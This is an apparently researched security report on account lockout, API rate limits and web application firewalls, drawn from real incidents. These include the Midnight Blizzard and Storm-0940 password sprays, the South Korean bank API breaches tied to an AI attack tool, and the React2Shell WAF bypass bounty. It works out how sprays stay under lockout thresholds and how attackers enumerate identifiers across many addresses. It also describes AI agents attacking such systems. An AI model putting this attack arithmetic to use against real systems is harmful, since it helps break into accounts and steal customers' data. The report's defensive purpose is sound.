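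A cyber range where only employees have logins would leave out all of this. Adding MFA to such a range might sharply reduce an agent's success, and that result would be correct for attacks on staff accounts. To represent a company like Northmere, the range would also need at least one partner application with realistic permissions and a credential the agent could find or steal.

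## Midnight Blizzard's password spray and the limits of account lockout

Nearly all of Storm-0940's password guesses in October 2026 ran into account lockouts. Three years earlier, Midnight Blizzard, a more patient group, had guessed its way into Microsoft by keeping its attempts few. Account lockout limits how many passwords an attacker can try on one account, which protects a strong password well but does much less for an organisation with thousands of accounts, where the attacker needs only one weak password.

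### How Midnight Blizzard got into Microsoft

Midnight Blizzard is Microsoft's name for a group that the US and UK governments identify as Russia's foreign intelligence service. According to Microsoft's *Midnight Blizzard guidance for responders on nation-state attack* (2024), the group sprayed passwords at a limited number of accounts and made few attempts, to avoid detection and lockouts. It also used residential proxies to spread the guesses over many IP addresses. The group guessed the password to an account without MFA in an old test tenant that was not used for real work.

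The intruders used the test account to take over an old test application that had elevated access to Microsoft's corporate systems. They created more applications, made a new user account to approve them, and used the old application to give them access to mailboxes. TechRepublic reports that the group got in during November 2023 and accessed the email of some senior leaders and members of the cybersecurity and legal staff. The group was initially looking for information about itself.

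Microsoft detected the intrusion on 12 January 2024, at least six weeks after it began. According to a Microsoft update quoted in Shefferman (2024), the volume of Midnight Blizzard's password sprays rose as much as tenfold in February, from an already large volume in January.

Microsoft's login service now applies lockout to every customer. If the test tenant had lockout, it probably slowed the attackers by making them limit their guesses, but it did not keep them out. In its report on the attack, Microsoft points to MFA rather than lockout, and its current policy would require MFA on such a tenant.

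### Threshold, counting window and duration

*Configuring Account Lockout* (Margosis, 2014) describes the three settings that control lockout in Windows. The threshold is the number of failed logins that locks the account. The counting window is the time after a failed login before Windows resets the count to zero. A successful login also resets the count. The duration is how long the account stays locked, during which even the correct password fails.

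Microsoft has changed its recommended lockout threshold more than once. Its guidance for Windows 7 was 50 failures, with a 15-minute window and a 15-minute lockout, which allowed an attacker 200 guesses an hour. For Windows 8 it lowered the threshold to five. In 2014 it raised it to ten, because its support engineers had seen many accidental lockouts as employees acquired more devices. A phone with an old saved password can fail to log in several times in a few seconds.

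Current lockout rules still vary widely. Tenable's *1.2.2 Ensure 'Account lockout threshold' is set to '5 or fewer'* gives the Windows 11 benchmark of the Center for Internet Security, a non-profit that publishes recommended settings. Stigaview's *WN25-AC-000020* gives the US defence rule for Windows Server 2025. *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, part of the *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) from the US standards body NIST, sets only an upper bound. The last column of the table shows how many guesses a day an attacker could make on one account by always stopping one short of the threshold.

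| Rule | Failures that lock the account | What happens then | Daily guesses without a lockout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Entra ID, default | 10, or 3 for US government customers | Locked for one minute, then for longer after further failures | No figure |
| Windows, Microsoft's recommendation | 10 within 10 minutes | Locked for 10 minutes | 1,296 |
| Center for Internet Security | 5 or fewer | Depends on the duration chosen | 576, with a 10-minute window |
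| US defence rule | 3 or fewer | Depends on the duration chosen | 288, with a 10-minute window |
| NIST | No more than 100 in a row | The password stops working until the owner registers again | 99, until the owner next logs in |

NIST's limit may suit neglected accounts better than the other limits do, though it looks lax. Its count of failed logins resets when the owner logs in, not after a set time. An attacker therefore gets up to 99 new guesses a day against an employee who logs in every morning, but only 99 in total against an abandoned account. The Windows rule allows 1,296 guesses a day against an abandoned account for as long as the account exists.

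Many Windows machines may have no lockout at all. Microsoft turned on its recommended lockout settings by default only for computers whose initial setup included the October 2022 updates. Tenable's *1.2.2 (L1) Ensure 'Account lockout threshold' is set to '10 or fewer'* lists an older default of zero, meaning accounts never lock. Microsoft's *Set the account lockout threshold to recommended value* gives two options, either zero or a threshold high enough to allow for typing errors. A cyber range without lockout can therefore be realistic.

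### Smart lockout and deliberate lockouts

Microsoft tolerates a threshold of zero because lockout also lets anyone who knows an employee's username lock that employee out by deliberately entering wrong passwords. If Northmere Freight locked accounts after three failures, 1,200 wrong passwords would shut out all 400 employees. Margosis points out that raising the threshold from 5 to 50 hardly helps, because a program can make either number of attempts very quickly. A short lockout limits the damage from a single burst of attempts, but the attacker can repeat it. If accounts stay locked until an administrator releases them, the attack can be crippling.

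Entra ID reduces this problem with smart lockout. Microsoft says the service counts failures from locations familiar to the account separately from failures elsewhere. An attacker abroad can therefore trigger a lockout for unfamiliar locations while the employee continues to log in from the office. The service also tracks the last three wrong passwords and does not count repeats of them, so a phone that keeps sending an outdated password won't lock its owner out. Microsoft doesn't guarantee that genuine users will never be locked out, and it doesn't disclose how quickly the lockouts lengthen, so that attackers cannot plan around them.

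### Why a spray stays under the limit

Suppose an organisation has N accounts and locks each one after T failures. An attacker can then make T − 1 guesses on every account in each counting window without locking any of them:

safe guesses per window = N × (T − 1)

With the recommended Windows settings, an attacker can make 3,600 guesses every ten minutes across Northmere's 400 accounts without locking any of them. A lockout threshold of three would cut this to 800, still enough to try the most popular passwords.

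Often the attacker needs far fewer. If a share p of accounts uses a particular password, and accounts are independent of one another, the chance that one guess on each account finds at least one match is

1 − (1 − p)^N

For 5,000 accounts and a password that 0.1% of them use, this chance is 1 − 0.999^5000, or about 99%. Each account has recorded at most one failure, so none of the thresholds in the table would lock any account. At Northmere, one such password would work 33% of the time. Nine equally popular passwords, which fit into one counting window, would raise the chance to 97%.

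A recent attack suggests that 0.1% is plausible. Proofpoint's *Spraying in the Andes* (2026) describes a spray against more than 5,700 accounts in 28 Microsoft 365 tenants. The attackers got into seven accounts, or about 0.12%, according to The Hacker News' *TeamFiltration Campaign Compromises Seven Microsoft 365 Accounts Using Default Passwords* (2026). All seven were service accounts, which are used by programs rather than people, and still had their default passwords. Such accounts probably cluster in organisations that never changed the defaults, so the formula overstates the danger to a company that has changed them.

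Lockout makes the most difference to mediocre passwords. At Storm-0940's peak rate of 2,900 guesses a minute, an attacker could try the 100,000 most common passwords on one account in 35 minutes. At 1,296 guesses a day, slow enough to avoid triggering the Windows lockout, that would take 77 days. A strong password hardly needs lockout. There are about 6.6 quadrillion passwords of eight random keyboard characters, and trying half of them would take two million years at the faster rate and seven billion at the slower one.

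### Why more agents don't get more guesses

The formula doesn't include the number of attackers because the login service stores the failure count with the account. If ten AI agents attack the same Northmere employee, they share nine safe guesses per window. Running the agents in different countries doesn't help, because Entra ID locks an account in all its data centres at once, although the exact number of failures it allows can vary slightly. Residential proxies get around limits on attempts per source, but not this per-account limit.

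Smart lockout counts wrong guesses from familiar and unfamiliar locations separately. An attacker who could also guess from the employee's usual location would therefore have two allowances, roughly doubling the total number of guesses, however many agents took part.

Agents can still improve a spray by finding more accounts or choosing better passwords. *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?* notes that conventional testing tools spray from a fixed list and do not carry account details from one step to the next. An agent that reads a company's files could guess the pattern its administrators use for new accounts, which would increase p without extra attempts.

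Attackers can also spread a password spray across accounts at many organisations. Datadog's *Password spraying campaign targets AWS root user accounts across 150+ organizations* (2026) describes a month of login attempts on root accounts, which have the most control over a company's Amazon cloud systems. The median organisation saw two attempts and none saw more than eight. Two failed logins in a month look like the owner's typing errors, so only somebody watching many organisations would notice the pattern. Datadog does not attribute the campaign to AI agents, but an agent could easily follow the same schedule.

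### Measures that do limit a spray

A banned-password list counters password spraying by reducing the share of accounts with a guessable password. NIST requires login services to compare every new password with a list of common, expected and leaked ones. It advises making the list long enough to cover what an attacker is likely to guess before reaching the attempt limit, and sees little benefit in a much longer list. Entra ID has a global list, and Packt explains that administrators can add their own entries. Northmere might ban its own name and the towns where it has depots.

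If such a list reduced the share of accounts using the sprayed password from 0.1% to 0.001%, the chance of a match among 5,000 accounts would fall from 99% to 5%. But the service checks the list only when somebody sets or changes a password, so a default password on a forgotten service account can survive for years after the company adopts the list.

Defenders have to compare logins across accounts to detect a password spray, because no single account shows anything unusual. MITRE's *Brute Force*, an entry in a widely used catalogue of attack techniques, describes the typical sign as the same password failing on dozens of usernames. But Entra ID's password-spray alert, as Microsoft described it in 2024, appears only after the attacker has logged in to an account. In a campaign that ITPro's *Hackers are on a huge Microsoft 365 password spraying spree* describes, the attempts appeared only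 in sign-in logs that do not always generate alerts, so companies that monitored only interactive logins missed them.

MFA prevents an attacker from logging in with a guessed password alone, but only on the login routes it covers. Huntress' *No (Bad) CAP* reports more than 81 million login attempts against Huntress customers in two weeks of June 2026. The attackers got into 78 accounts at 64 organisations, roughly one account per million attempts. They used old leaked passwords, according to Expert Insights' *Massive Password Spray Campaign Targeting M365 Accounts With 81 Million Login Attempts*, and an outdated login method that does not support a second factor.

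Of the 23 organisations hit on one day of that campaign, 15 had MFA but had not applied it to this route. Lockout could have done little to protect the compromised accounts, because their leaked passwords were still valid. Closing the outdated route, or extending the MFA rules to block it, would have stopped these logins.

### AI agents that set off lockouts

The best-documented spray by AI agents was much cruder than Midnight Blizzard's. *A password spray hit 2,250 Microsoft 365 tenants* (Rojas, 2026) adds a detail missing from earlier accounts of Storm-0940's October attack, which is that Microsoft saw no successful login. More than 111,000 of the 151,000 failed logins came on one day, and 48 of the 327 accounts received over 1,000 failures each. An attacker gains nothing by guessing passwords for an account that is already locked, so most of this effort was wasted.

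The group previously had access to better methods. Microsoft's *Chinese threat actor Storm-0940 uses credentials from password spray attacks* (2024) links it to passwords obtained by spraying through a network of hijacked devices. In contrast, Focused Hunts' *Storm-0940* (2026) advises defenders looking for the 2026 activity to search for bursts of failures from a single hosting address. An operator could instruct AI agents to stop after nine attempts, so these bursts are not an inherent weakness of such agents. It is unclear whether the operator neglected to do this or did not mind the lockouts.

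Lockout helped stop this spray, but it is hard to say how much. Entra ID returns an error labelled "IdsLocked" when it blocks a login because of suspicious traffic, whether or not the password is right. If Microsoft's count of lockouts relied on that label, the agents' IP address may have triggered some of them, rather than the number of failed logins on an account.

Weak passwords may also have been rare. If the service checked about 3,000 guesses, and each password tried was in use on 0.1% of accounts, the agents would have had a 95% chance of guessing at least one correctly. Their failure suggests that few targets used common passwords, that the agents guessed badly, or that a second factor stopped them after a correct guess.

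Other agents in the field are also noisy, but harder to block by address. *Agentic Attacks in the Wild* (McCarthy and Ramati, 2026) describes agents that spray passwords, flood sign-up and password-reset pages, and label their own work with words such as "pentest". In one campaign, linked with varying confidence to more than a dozen organisations, almost every request came from a different address, and the agents used over 220 addresses against one target. The successful break-in that the paper describes in detail began with stolen credentials for a code repository, not a guessed password.

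Laboratory tests have so far added little to this evidence. *Autonomous Active Directory Exploitation via Multi-Model Harness Orchestration* (dos Santos, 2026) tested agents on Game of Active Directory, a deliberately vulnerable practice network of five virtual machines. An agent in such a network has many ways to advance without guessing a password, so its overall success rate is a poor measure of lockout's effect.

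Small ranges also have too few accounts for a realistic spray. If 0.1% of people use a particular password, trying it once on each of 50 accounts has a 5% chance of getting into at least one, compared with 99% in an organisation with 5,000 accounts. A builder who added lockout to the small range might see password guessing almost disappear and conclude that the control works, even though the same setting would barely hinder a spray against a large company.

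## The South Korean bank breaches: rate limits on APIs and logins

A password spray stays under a lockout threshold by making few attempts on each account. Attackers who broke into South Korean financial institutions in September and October 2026 spread their requests in a similar way, asking for one customer's record after another. The underlying fault was that the systems that leaked returned data without checking who was entitled to it. A rate limit can only slow that kind of loss, and the published accounts do not establish whether these systems had one.

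### How the attackers got the data

Seven institutions disclosed breaches between late September and early October, according to Vehent. The attackers used application programming interfaces (APIs), which answer requests from other programs, such as a bank's mobile app. They found APIs that returned sensitive data, then repeated the requests in bulk with different identifiers.

CrowdStrike linked the attacks to the AI attack tool ARTEX after recovering session records from the attacker's own servers. Lee reported in *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* (2026) that the tool ran mainly on DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash model. The attacker had little skill. Moon reported in *AI gave the hacker the tools, weak security opened the door* (2026) that CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers answered "All of it" when asked what the AI had made possible. Meyers also mentioned database injection,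 so some of the data may have leaked in other ways.

The best-described breach is the one at Shinhan Bank, which had a mobile page where loan brokers could track applications from customers they had referred. 헤럴드경제 미주판's *대출모집인 전용 서비스 ‘보안 구멍’…신한은행 정보유출 원인* (2026) reports that the attacker studied how the page communicated with the server and bypassed the identity check. The attacker then entered random customer numbers and similar values until some returned records, and used those numbers to retrieve phone numbers, incomes and loan limits.

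Shinhan had already checked its identity verification service for ways around the login in 2024, at the regulator's request, and dealt with what it found, according to *약한 고리 노린 해킹에 속수무책 은행권…'인증우회 취약' 알고도 뚫렸다* (조, 2026). It is unclear whether that check covered the brokers' page. KB Kookmin Bank and Hana Bank also lost data through supporting systems for their staff, but their main banking systems were unaffected.

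The FBI puts the number of people affected at about 67,000. Shinhan accounted for 25,729 of them and Hana for 89. KB Kookmin first reported 119 but later raised its count to 2,210, according to EconoTimes' *KB Kookmin Bank Says 2,210 People Affected by Cyberattack* (2026). The three banks account for about 28,000 people, so most of the FBI's total must come from other institutions. The Korean authorities' broader count had reached 16 firms and about 100,000 records by 14 October, but 도 (2026), in *금융권 해킹사고 16곳·10만건 유출⋯금융위, 보안체계 전면 재점검*, reports that the authorities were still investigating whether the incidents shared an attacker or involved AI.

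### The missing authorisation check

Authentication establishes who is making a request, and authorisation determines what that person may see. Suppose a Northmere Freight customer logs in to track parcel 48213. If the server checks only that the customer has logged in, changing the number to 48214 brings up a stranger's name and address. Security testers call this flaw an insecure direct object reference, or broken object-level authorisation. Vehent considers it the main fault in the Korean systems and points out that testers have been reporting it for twenty years.

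To fix this, the server has to check whether the requester may see a record each time somebody requests it. Shinhan's page could have let brokers see only the customers they brought in. Somebody without a broker's login would then have been refused every record, no matter how many customer numbers they guessed, and a stolen broker account would have exposed only that broker's customers.

The size of a leak like this depends on three quantities:

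records lost = requests per minute × share of requests that return a new record × minutes until somebody stops the attack

A rate limit reduces how many requests an attacker can make in a given time, and good monitoring shortens the time before someone notices the attack. An authorisation check blocks nearly all requests for data the requester isn't allowed to see, so it works even if the bank has no rate limit and nobody notices the attack.

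The number of guesses needed to find each customer also depends on how the bank numbers its customers. If the numbers are consecutive, almost every guess matches a customer. If only one possible number in 100,000 were in use, collecting 25,729 records would take about 2.6 billion requests, or 49 years at 100 requests a minute. Even a loose rate limit is therefore effective when identifiers are long and random, unless the attacker finds a list of valid ones.

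### Fixed windows, sliding windows and token buckets

A fixed window is the simplest kind of rate limit. The server counts the requests from each source and resets the count at the start of every minute. With a limit of 100, a client can send 100 requests in the last second of one minute and another 100 in the first second of the next, so the server has to handle 200 in two seconds.

A sliding window prevents this by always counting the last 60 seconds. Storing the exact time of every request takes a lot of memory on a busy service, so many systems use an estimate:

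estimated count = requests this minute + requests last minute × share of last minute that falls within the last 60 seconds

Suppose a client sent 80 requests in the previous minute and has sent 30 in the first 15 seconds of this one. The estimate is 30 + 80 × 0.75 = 90, so the server accepts the next request.

A token bucket deliberately allows short bursts. Each client has a bucket with a fixed number of tokens, which have nothing to do with session tokens. Every request uses one, and the server adds new ones at a steady rate until the bucket is full. When the bucket is empty, the server refuses or delays requests. The most a client can send in t minutes is

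bucket size + refill rate × t

This suits an app that loads 50 items when somebody opens it and then sends almost nothing.

The choice of rate-limiting method hardly matters against an attacker copying a whole customer database. At 100 requests a minute, looking up a million identifiers takes 10,000 minutes, or about seven days. Starting with a full bucket of 300 tokens would save the attacker three minutes.

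### What the limit counts

It matters much more whether the server counts requests by address, by account, by key or across the whole service. If it counts by address, an attacker with 50 addresses can try the million identifiers in 3.3 hours. According to Lee, Korean police linked 28 addresses to the bank attacks, and an attacker with that many would need about six hours. The table compares the options, assuming the attacker has one account and one key.

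| What the server counts | Assumed limit | Time from one address | Time from 50 addresses | What weakens the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests per address | 100 a minute | 6.9 days | 3.3 hours | More addresses |
| Requests per account | 100 a minute | 6.9 days | 6.9 days | More accounts, or a way around the login |
| Requests per API key | 100 a minute | 6.9 days | 6.9 days | More keys |
| Requests to the whole service | 1,000 a minute | 16.7 hours | 16.7 hours | A high limit to leave room for genuine users |

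An account limit can be much stricter than the one in the table, because one person rarely needs many records. If Shinhan had let each broker look up 50 customers a day, collecting 25,729 records through one account would have taken 515 days. But the attacker got around the identity check, so the server may have had no account to apply the limit to.

An API key identifies the program or company that sends a request. If a bank puts the same key in every copy of its app, a rate limit on that key works much like a limit on the whole service.

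An attacker cannot raise a service-wide limit by using more addresses or accounts. But the limit has to be high enough for the busiest genuine traffic, and an attacker who uses it up shuts everyone else out, much as someone can lock employees out of their accounts by deliberately entering wrong passwords. The bank can avoid shutting out genuine users by having the limit alert staff instead of blocking requests.

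The same arithmetic applies to logins. Suppose an attacker has an employee's password and is guessing the six-digit code from an authenticator app. If the service accepts only the current code, each guess has a one-in-a-million chance of being right, and the attacker needs about 693,000 guesses for a 50% chance of getting in. At 100 guesses a minute per address, that takes 4.8 days from one address and 2.3 hours from 50. If the service instead allows five guesses an hour on each account, that many guesses takes about 16 years, however many addresses the attacker uses.

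### Whether any limits stopped the attackers

On 1 October, 헤럴드경제 미주판 expected investigators to examine whether Shinhan could adequately detect and block repeated lookups. Later accounts do not show whether the page had a rate limit and, if so, what it counted or whether it ever took effect. They also omit the number of failed lookups, which would help reconstruct the attack.

Shinhan took 15 hours and 26 minutes to notice the attack, according to a lawmaker's figures in 임 (2026), in *[2026 국감] 4년 만에 모인 5대 은행장…해킹 사과·이자 장사 해명 '진땀' [종합]*. If the attacker stole records at a steady rate over that time, the rate was 28 a minute, or 56 requests a minute if each customer required two lookups. Unless many guesses failed, the attacker would have stayed under a limit of 100 requests a minute per address. If the attacker instead took everything in one hour, one lookup per customer would have meant more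 than 400 requests a minute. A per-address limit would then have slowed an attacker using one address, but perhaps not one using several.

A lawmaker told a parliamentary audit that KB Kookmin had seen the first access at 11:19 pm on 27 September, but took it for routine abnormal traffic and only blocked the address. The attacker returned through a Vietnamese address early on 29 September and took 81 more people's data, according to 도 (2026), in *[2026 국감] "국민은행 해킹 늑장 대응"⋯로그 삭제 지시 의혹도*. The bank's staff therefore had more than a day to find the flaw or take the system offline. A rate limit would have given them a similar opportunity, which they could also have missed.

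Under the formula for records lost, a rate limit prevents much more loss when staff respond quickly. Suppose Shinhan had capped the whole page at 20 records a minute, and that this was enough for genuine brokers. Over 15 hours and 26 minutes, the attacker could still have taken 18,520 records, only 28% fewer than in the real attack. If the cap had also triggered an alert and staff had closed the page within an hour, the attacker could have taken at most 1,200 records, 95% fewer than in the real attack.

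Such an alert has to count patterns across requests. Vehent notes that the traffic came from dozens of addresses in several countries and that no single request looked unusual. The warning signs were sessions that touched unusually many customers, identifiers that changed systematically, and the same kind of query arriving from one address after another. A limit on the number of different customers each session may view would respond to the first sign. Detecting similar queries from changing addresses requires counting them across the whole service.

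Two other large banks, Woori and NH NongHyup, were also attacked but found no leak. The head of the financial regulator credited Woori's MFA and NongHyup's small number of exposed systems, according to 임 (2026), in *[2026 국감] 이찬진 "금융권 외부 노출 시스템 전수조사 다시 지시*. The banks themselves said that Woori's login relies on designated tablets and phones, and that NongHyup had no separate external system for loan brokers. Neither explanation mentions rate limits. The two cases are weak evidence about any of these controls, because the attacker may have tried less hard at these banks, and the lawmaker who presented the explanations wanted someone to verify that the measures had worked.

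### How limits affect an agent that reasons

An AI agent that reasons before each request sends few requests. If each step takes ten seconds, the agent sends six a minute and never reaches a limit of 100 a minute. Few request counts from real attacks have been published, but those available also suggest that limits barely slow the search for a flaw. The FBI saw agents use about 500 requests to look for hidden parts of a website, which would take five minutes at 100 a minute. CrowdStrike reported that Vapor Panda's agents ran 1,500 commands an hour, or 25 a minute, although a single command can start a program that sends thousands of requests.

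Copying data takes far more requests. At six requests a minute, going through a million identifiers would take about 116 days, so an agent that had found the flaw would probably write a short program to send the requests. The rate limit would restrict that program like any other.

Reasoning can still help an agent at this stage. When a server rejects a request for exceeding the limit, its response often includes how long to wait, and an agent can slow its program down to match. It might also work out how a bank forms its customer numbers and skip unlikely ones. If that raised the share of successful guesses from one in ten to one in two, the attacker would need a fifth as many requests, which would cancel out a limit five times as strict.

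Whether a rate limit changes an agent's score in a cyber range therefore depends partly on the goal. An agent that has to recover one password hash, as in Zero Energy, may never need many requests in a short time. If the goal were to copy 25,000 customer records within the two hours that *AGENTCYBERRANGE* allows, the agent would need 208 successful requests a minute. With one account limited to 100 requests a minute, it would fail and score zero. A real attacker with the same account would finish in just over four hours, much less time than Shinhan took to notice its breach.

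## React2Shell and PHP2Shell: web application firewalls under attack

Unlike a rate limit, which only counts requests, a web application firewall (WAF) inspects their contents and blocks those that resemble attacks. In December 2025 and again in October 2026, researchers disclosed flaws that could let an attacker take over a web server without logging in, and WAF companies wrote emergency rules to protect sites that had not yet installed a fix. The first case, React2Shell, produced unusually good figures on what it costs to get past a WAF. The second, PHP2Shell, shows how quickly companies can deploy a filter, but few attackers had a working exploit, so it is a poor test of whether the filters could stop attacks.

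### How a WAF decides

Most WAF rules are signatures, which describe text from known attacks, such as a fragment of database code in a field meant for a parcel number. A signature can be very precise, but it misses attacks that nobody has described yet.

An anomaly score adds up weaker clues. Suppose Northmere Freight's WAF gives a request three points for an unusual symbol and two for a database keyword, and blocks requests that reach five. A request from a customer called O'Brien scores three because of the apostrophe and gets through, but one with both the symbol and a database keyword is blocked. The Core Rule Set, a free collection of rules for WAFs, works this way with its own point values.

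Some WAFs also use a learned model, a program trained on many examples to estimate how likely a request is to be an attack. It can catch reworded attacks that match no signature, but its mistakes are harder to explain and correct. According to the hosting company Cloudways, Cloudflare combines signatures with a learned model to respond quickly without blocking too many genuine visitors. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for roughly a fifth of the web, also sells bot detection, as other vendors do. Bot detection classifies the visitor rather than the request.

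### Why a WAF and an application can read a request differently

The WAF reads a request first, and then the application reads it again with different software. Suppose a request to Northmere's tracking page contains the parcel-number field twice. The WAF might check only the first copy while the website uses the second, unchecked one. Cloudflare's *WAF Release* (2026), a log of rule changes, lists three general rules from March 2026 against requests of this kind.

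Hacktron, a security company, took part in a contest to defeat Vercel's WAF. Its *$170k in Bypasses* explains that several programs may handle a request between the WAF and the application, and each can interpret it slightly differently. A general-purpose WAF cannot account for how all of them behave, so even a complete list of attack patterns would leave gaps.

### Missed attacks and blocked customers

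Suspicious characters also appear in genuine traffic, so strict rules block customers and loose ones miss attacks. In an invented example, Northmere's website receives 200,000 genuine requests and 50 attack requests a day:

| Setting | Attacks blocked | Genuine requests blocked | Attacks missed per day | Genuine requests blocked per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 98% | 0.1% | 1 | 200 |
| Loose | 80% | 0.01% | 10 | 20 |

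The strict setting blocks only one genuine request in a thousand, yet four out of five of the requests it blocks come from customers. A company that loses orders this way has good reason to loosen the rule.

The loose setting is much weaker against an attacker who keeps trying. If each new version of an attack has an independent chance of being blocked, the chance that at least one of n versions gets through is

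1 − (share blocked)^n

An attacker needs four versions for a better than even chance of getting past the loose setting and 35 for the strict one. An agent that tried a new version every ten seconds would send 35 in about six minutes. In practice, similar wordings tend to fail together, so the versions are not independent, and some WAFs block a source that triggers too many rules. But once one version works, the attacker can reuse it until somebody changes the rule.

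Cloudflare manages this trade-off by first running new rules in a mode that only records what they would have blocked. In April 2026, after such a trial, it enabled a rule against one known flaw in a SolarWinds product but left several general rules against database injection disabled. Cloudflare gave no reason in the log, but general rules are more likely to block legitimate requests.

In an emergency, companies have less time for such trials. *PHP2Shell ModSecurity Fix Blocking CMS Saves* (Taylor, 2026) describes a fix for servers that run cPanel, a control panel used by hosting companies. To block PHP2Shell attacks, it made the WAF inspect the body of every request, including the text that a website's editors submit. Old rules that had never applied to this text then stopped editors from saving pages in WordPress and Joomla.

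### React2Shell and the emergency rules

React is a widely used library for building web pages. Vercel, a hosting company, develops Next.js, a framework based on React. React2Shell was a flaw in how React's server-side code rebuilt data from a visitor's request. It let an attacker run code on the server without logging in.

Lachlan Davidson reported the React2Shell flaw to Meta, which maintains React, on 29 November 2025, according to the timeline in *Playing Cat and Mouse with WAF* by contest participants maple3142 and Ginoah. It was disclosed on 3 December, and working demonstrations were public within two days. Companies that had not updated by then depended on whatever filter screened traffic to their site.

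Cloudflare deployed protection before the public advisory. Its *React2Shell and related RSC vulnerabilities threat brief* reports that the rules blocked matching requests by default for free and paying customers, and that the company later added another rule against bypasses. Cloudflare counted more than a billion attempts to exploit the flaw in the first 11 days after disclosure.

That number measures how hard attackers tried, not how many attacks the WAF prevented. Many requests probably went to sites that did not use the vulnerable software, where they would have failed anyway. Successful bypasses may also be missing from the count, because a WAF that doesn't detect an attack doesn't record it as one.

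*Our $1 million hacker challenge for React2Shell* (2025) reports that Vercel's WAF blocked over six million attempts against sites running vulnerable versions of Next.js, including 2.3 million in one day. Some would presumably have succeeded without the WAF, though the total does not show how many used a working exploit.

### What a bypass cost

On 6 December, Vercel began offering $50,000 for each new way past its WAF. It worked with 116 researchers, paid out more than $1 million and made 20 changes to the WAF in 48 hours. That averages one change every 2.4 hours, but a single fix may have taken longer because Vercel could work on several at once.

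There were probably 23 bypasses. One of the winners gave this figure in an account quoted by mtlynch, in *The React2Shell Story and What Happened Next.js*. A total of $1.15 million for 23 bypasses fits Vercel's "over $1 million" better than exactly $1 million for 20. One change to a WAF can close more than one hole, so the two counts do not conflict.

In a post shared by leonardomso, Vercel's Malte Ubl counted 15 unique issues after the first weekend, so about eight more followed. The talk by maple3142 and Ginoah covers ten bypasses. The first five relied on differences in how programs read a request, and the other five used a new way to exploit the flaw itself. Fixing one kind of weakness in the WAF therefore left another open.

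The $50,000 price is probably well above what a bypass cost to find. The prizes average about $9,900 across all 116 researchers. This is only a rough guide to effort, since some were presumably also working for the challenge or the publicity, and people who find nothing still spend time looking. But it suggests that a well-funded criminal group could afford a bypass.

Skilled researchers may have been scarcer than bounty money. Davidson and the winner quoted by mtlynch found five of the 23 bypasses, so if Vercel also paid for all ten in the talk, two pairs of researchers found 15 of them. An earlier bounty on the Core Rule Set (CRS) also suggests that skill was scarce. CRS's *What we learnt from our bug bounty program* (2023) recounts that a first attempt failed because ordinary bounty hunters were not interested. When the organisers invited people who had already published WAF bypasses,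 they received 175 reports and could not keep up.

AI agents could make this skill much cheaper. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy cost $168, so $50,000 would pay for almost 300 such runs. Breaking into that network is a different task, so the comparison does not show that the model could have found any of the 23 bypasses. But the bounty price would not deter an attacker whose agent could find them.

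A criminal's bypass could also last longer than one from the contest. Researchers told Vercel about each bypass to collect the prize, which let the company close it. An unreported bypass would work until Vercel noticed the attacks or happened to change the relevant rule.

### PHP2Shell and filters that arrived before the patch

PHP is a programming language that runs nearly 70% of websites. PHP2Shell refers to two flaws in the language's own software, each with a severity score of 9.2 out of 10. AI helped find them. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, about the company's programme for securing open-source software, reports that the security company Calif used GPT-5.6 Sol to identify a critical flaw. Another company, Wiz, found both flaws independently. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every run on Zero Energy, so a model that scores poorly on a range can still be useful to an expert looking for a way in.

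OpenAI, PHP's maintainers and several security companies spent about two months preparing fixes and filters in secret. Krazit (2026), in *How the security community found the PHP flaws*, writes that word of the flaws leaked at the last moment, before the fixed versions of PHP were ready.

*Widespread PHP Flaw May Cause Many Site Outages Today* (Krebs, 2026) reports that Cloudflare's rules were active for all its customers by 03:02 UTC on 21 October, about 11 hours before the scheduled release of the fix. Some attackers acted earlier. *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Amazon's report of an attempt on 17 October, found in data from the company's decoy servers. *PHP2Shell in the wild* (OffSeq, 2026) records a request resembling an exploit at another set of decoys on the evening of 20 October.

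| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 October | Somebody tries to exploit the flaws on Amazon's decoy servers |
| 20 October, 21:57 | OffSeq's decoys receive their first exploit-like request |
| 21 October, 03:02 | Cloudflare's rules protect all its customers |
| 21 October, 14:00 | PHP's scheduled release of fixed versions |

Anyone who already knew the flaws therefore had several days to exploit them before the filter arrived, even though it came 11 hours before the patch. Sites without such a service had to wait for the patch or find another filter. CrowdSec's *PHP2Shell Virtual Patching* (2026), published two days after the patch, offered free rules against known exploits. It points out that updating can take time because companies have to test the new version or wait for their hosting provider.

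Cloudflare also used PHP2Shell to introduce a WAF feature that compares each request with the server's response. *Хакер уже внутри, но секреты ещё можно спасти* (Antipov, 2026) explains that the WAF can withhold a response that appears to contain stolen data, such as a configuration file with database passwords. This helps with requests that look ambiguous on their own. But the server has already processed the request by then, so the WAF cannot undo a command the attacker ran or a file they changed.

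### Whether the PHP2Shell filters held

Cloudflare saw attackers change the structure of their requests to get around its rules. Antipov notes that these observations cannot show how many break-ins succeeded. Real attempts were also difficult to count because two look-alike campaigns were running at the same time, as found by Fastly, another company that filters web traffic.

There were no reports of mass break-ins in the following days, but the filters may not be the reason. In late October, the security analyst Adrian Sanabria wrote that none of the public exploits appeared to work and that he had seen no evidence of any breach. The flaws were very hard to exploit, and the companies with working exploits had not released them. An attack that would fail without a WAF cannot be used to judge whether the WAF works.

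React2Shell was a much harder test for WAFs than PHP2Shell because working exploits were public almost immediately. The contest produced about 23 bypasses of Vercel's filter alone, even though Vercel develops Next.js and could be expected to know how the framework reads requests. The absence of known PHP2Shell breaches is therefore weak evidence that WAFs would resist a capable agent.

### Why some sites went offline instead

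On 21 October, the Netherlands shut down DigiD, the login service for its government websites, and Finland took all its public government web services offline (林, 2026, *PHP脆弱性、海外では“政府サイトごと停止”も オランダの電子認証やWikipedia関連サービスなどにも影響*). The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, also shut down several systems until it could update them safely. *PHP2Shell漏洞衝擊 維基媒體預防性下線部分系統、Wikipedia一度無法存取* (阿利恩 Alion, 2026) reports that British, EU and US security agencies advised organisations to consider going offline if they could not update immediately.

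Tsai quotes the PHP developer Gina Peter Banyard, who wrote that "the only mitigation is patching / upgrading PHP". An administrator who read this had little reason to trust a filter alone. A short closure causes known and limited disruption, whereas a break-in at a national login service could expose millions of people. Closing a site also blocks attacks that nobody has described yet, which a signature cannot do.

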